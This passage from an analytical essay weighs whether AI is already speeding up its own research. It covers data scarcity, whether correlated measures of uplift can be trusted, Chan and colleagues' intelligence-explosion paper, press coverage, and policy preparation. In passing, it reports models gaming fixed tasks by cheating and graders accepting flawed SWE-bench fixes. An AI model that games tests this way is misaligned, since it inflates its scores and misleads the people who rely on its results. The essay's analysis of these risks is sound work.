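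Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. The internet is full of advice on negotiating or running a company but has few records of the steps people took and whether they worked. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other tasks, he says, training a language model is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model that learns from far fewer examples would not solve this problem if no relevant examples exist.

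He also doubts that AI could create the missing examples, since it could not check whether success in a simulation carried over to the real task. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Some information, such as which of two products customers will buy, does not exist until they act. An AI that improved itself in an isolated data centre would therefore raise its benchmark scores much more than its ability to do tasks in the outside world.

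The best reply to Reed's argument is that the feedback loop requires only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. An AI could become much better at improving AI and remain a poor negotiator. If so, the argument limits what the loop would produce but doesn't rule out the loop. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general. An AI with superhuman hacking skills could do great harm even if it could not run a company.

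AI may also make it faster to build training environments, in which models practise tasks. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, of one engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes a single weakness. At the CSET workshop, an employee of a frontier company said he was using AI to generate around a thousand such environments, which would take one engineer about 20 years at a week each. The AI-generated environments may differ greatly in quality from those built by engineers, and AI can probably make them most easily for tasks that a program can grade, which Reed already expects models to master.

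The disagreement is about forecasts, and Reed's prediction is fairly easy to test. If he is right, models should improve much faster at AI research than at work for which companies have little data, and they should catch up in a field only after people in that field start using them and sharing the results.

### Do several weak measures add up?

Favaro and Clark rely on several measures that agree with each other. They note that the rise in merged code fits staff's estimates of their own output, and that those estimates fit the company's other observations. Whether these measures show that AI is speeding up research depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

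Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that AI is substantially speeding up a laboratory's research. Three measures then rise, and each was twice as likely to rise if AI is speeding up research as if it isn't. If the measures' errors are unrelated, the odds are multiplied by 2 three times and become 8 to 3, or about 73%. But if all three rise whenever staff use AI more, the second and third add nothing to the first, and the odds become only 2 to 3, or 40%.

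Five measures of AI automation could all rise without research getting any faster. Suppose managers tell everyone to use agents for as much as possible, and the agents add nothing to the research. AI's share of code rises because agents now write it. Lines merged rise because agents write longer code and build tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered to build. Staff report large gains because they think of how long all this new work would have taken by hand. An automation index rises as people delegate whole tasks instead of single steps. The success rate assigned by a Claude judge could also improve as staff learn which tasks to hand over.

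People usually keep using a tool because it helps, so heavier use is some evidence of a benefit. But METR's 2025 trial showed that skilled developers can be wrong about whether a tool helps them.

Anthropic's code counts and staff estimates were both high when Mythos Preview appeared, yet the company credited people with the model's unusually large improvement. Anyone who had concluded from those measures that AI was behind the improvement would have been wrong. However, research takes time to reach a new model, so some of AI's help in early 2026 may have gone into later models.

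Cheating can raise a model's score on a fixed task, but heavier use cannot. Heavier use alone also cannot make a company's models improve faster, as METR found at Anthropic, although more chips or new human ideas can. Code counts, fixed-task scores and the overall pace of improvement together therefore make a better case for early recursive self-improvement than five counts of activity.

Results on fixed tasks and the measured pace of improvement are not fully independent, though, because the company's capability index is based on benchmark scores. If models are improving mainly at well-specified tasks, both measures will overstate how much they are improving at research as a whole.

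The measures also agree much better on direction than on size. Agreement on direction is weak evidence, because almost any count of AI activity would have risen in 2026. Agreement on size would be more convincing, and there is one rough example. Kwa's uncorrected estimate of uplift, which starts from the eightfold rise in merged code, implies research about 1.8 times as fast under a formula he cites. That is close to METR's ratio of 1.9 for the pace of improvement.

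These two estimates have different sources of error, so the match is some evidence for both. But it could easily be a coincidence, because Kwa prefers a lower estimate of uplift, which would give a slower pace, and METR's ratio includes any contribution from extra staff and human ideas.

Companies also choose which measures to publish. If a laboratory tracks 20 and reports the six that rose most, those six will all show an increase, whatever is happening to its research. Chan and colleagues recommend requiring every company to report standard indicators, which would remove much of this problem.

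### A position between the two sides

On 28 September 2026, Chan and 21 co-authors published a paper on an "intelligence explosion", which they define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The co-authors include Clark, Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and they do not claim that an explosion has begun. However, they think there is a coherent path to one that fits the existing evidence.

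Estimates from past research suggest that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion once AI did all of the work. The evidence on whether limited compute for experiments would prevent one is mixed, and the evidence on tasks that are hard to automate is indirect. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs, which can take three months or more. If each model had to finish a three-month run before work on the next could start, a laboratory could produce at most four generations a year, however fast its agents were. It might avoid the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but nobody knows how much improvement that would allow.

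Chan and colleagues take the possibility seriously largely because of scale. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, they calculate, one company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions. After full automation, this workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years even if efficiency kept improving only at its current pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

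Press accounts emphasised different parts of the paper. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing held it back. It omits that this period begins only after AI has taken over all of the research, so a reader could think the authors expect that speed-up by early 2028. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* stresses that the evidence is preliminary and mixed, and that the paper does not present an explosion as inevitable, but does not mention the paper's judgement that productivity gains are probably approaching the threshold.

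This position is compatible with Amodei's statement if he meant that a feedback loop exists and is getting stronger, but not if he meant that the loop already sustains its own acceleration. Clark could therefore sign the paper, write that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived, and expect it within a few years without contradicting himself.

### Acting before the proof arrives

The remaining argument for using the label now is that waiting for proof may leave too little time to respond. Outsiders could be among the last to see that proof. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, reports that 17 of 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Some responses also take a long time to prepare. Favaro and Clark want the world to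 have the option of a verified slowdown, but note that verification systems for other technologies took decades to build.

More data may not produce agreement either. CSET found that experts interpret evidence through different assumptions about how AI research works. Suppose next year's models do 90% of a laboratory's tasks. Someone who thinks the last tasks are the hardest will expect progress to level off, while someone who thinks they are ordinary tasks that models have not yet learned will expect it to accelerate. Still, participants at the workshop broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and that preparation should start now.

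The best reply is that this is a reason to prepare and has no bearing on whether the label is accurate. People buy fire insurance without claiming their house is on fire. Calling today's automation recursive self-improvement to get attention could also backfire. If progress then levels off for a few years, people may be slower to believe the next warning.

The time a late warning would leave can only be forecast. In Burtsev's model, a loop only slightly above the threshold is hard to detect but slow, with improvements taking years to double. A loop is more dangerous if it strengthens so quickly between one model and the next that a laboratory goes from clearly below the threshold to well above it before anyone has finished measuring.

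How much evidence a government needs also depends on what it wants to do. A rule that companies must report how they divide their research spending would be a small burden even if Lambert is right and progress turns out to be nearly linear. Chan and colleagues also suggest a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, which would be a very heavy burden if there were no explosion to prevent. According to Exame, they warn that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Reed thinks the growing focus on what companies do internally may be misplaced, since he expects the important advances to come through deployment and real-world data. In Field's interviews, almost all the researchers favoured transparency measures, but they were split on whether regulators should set red lines.
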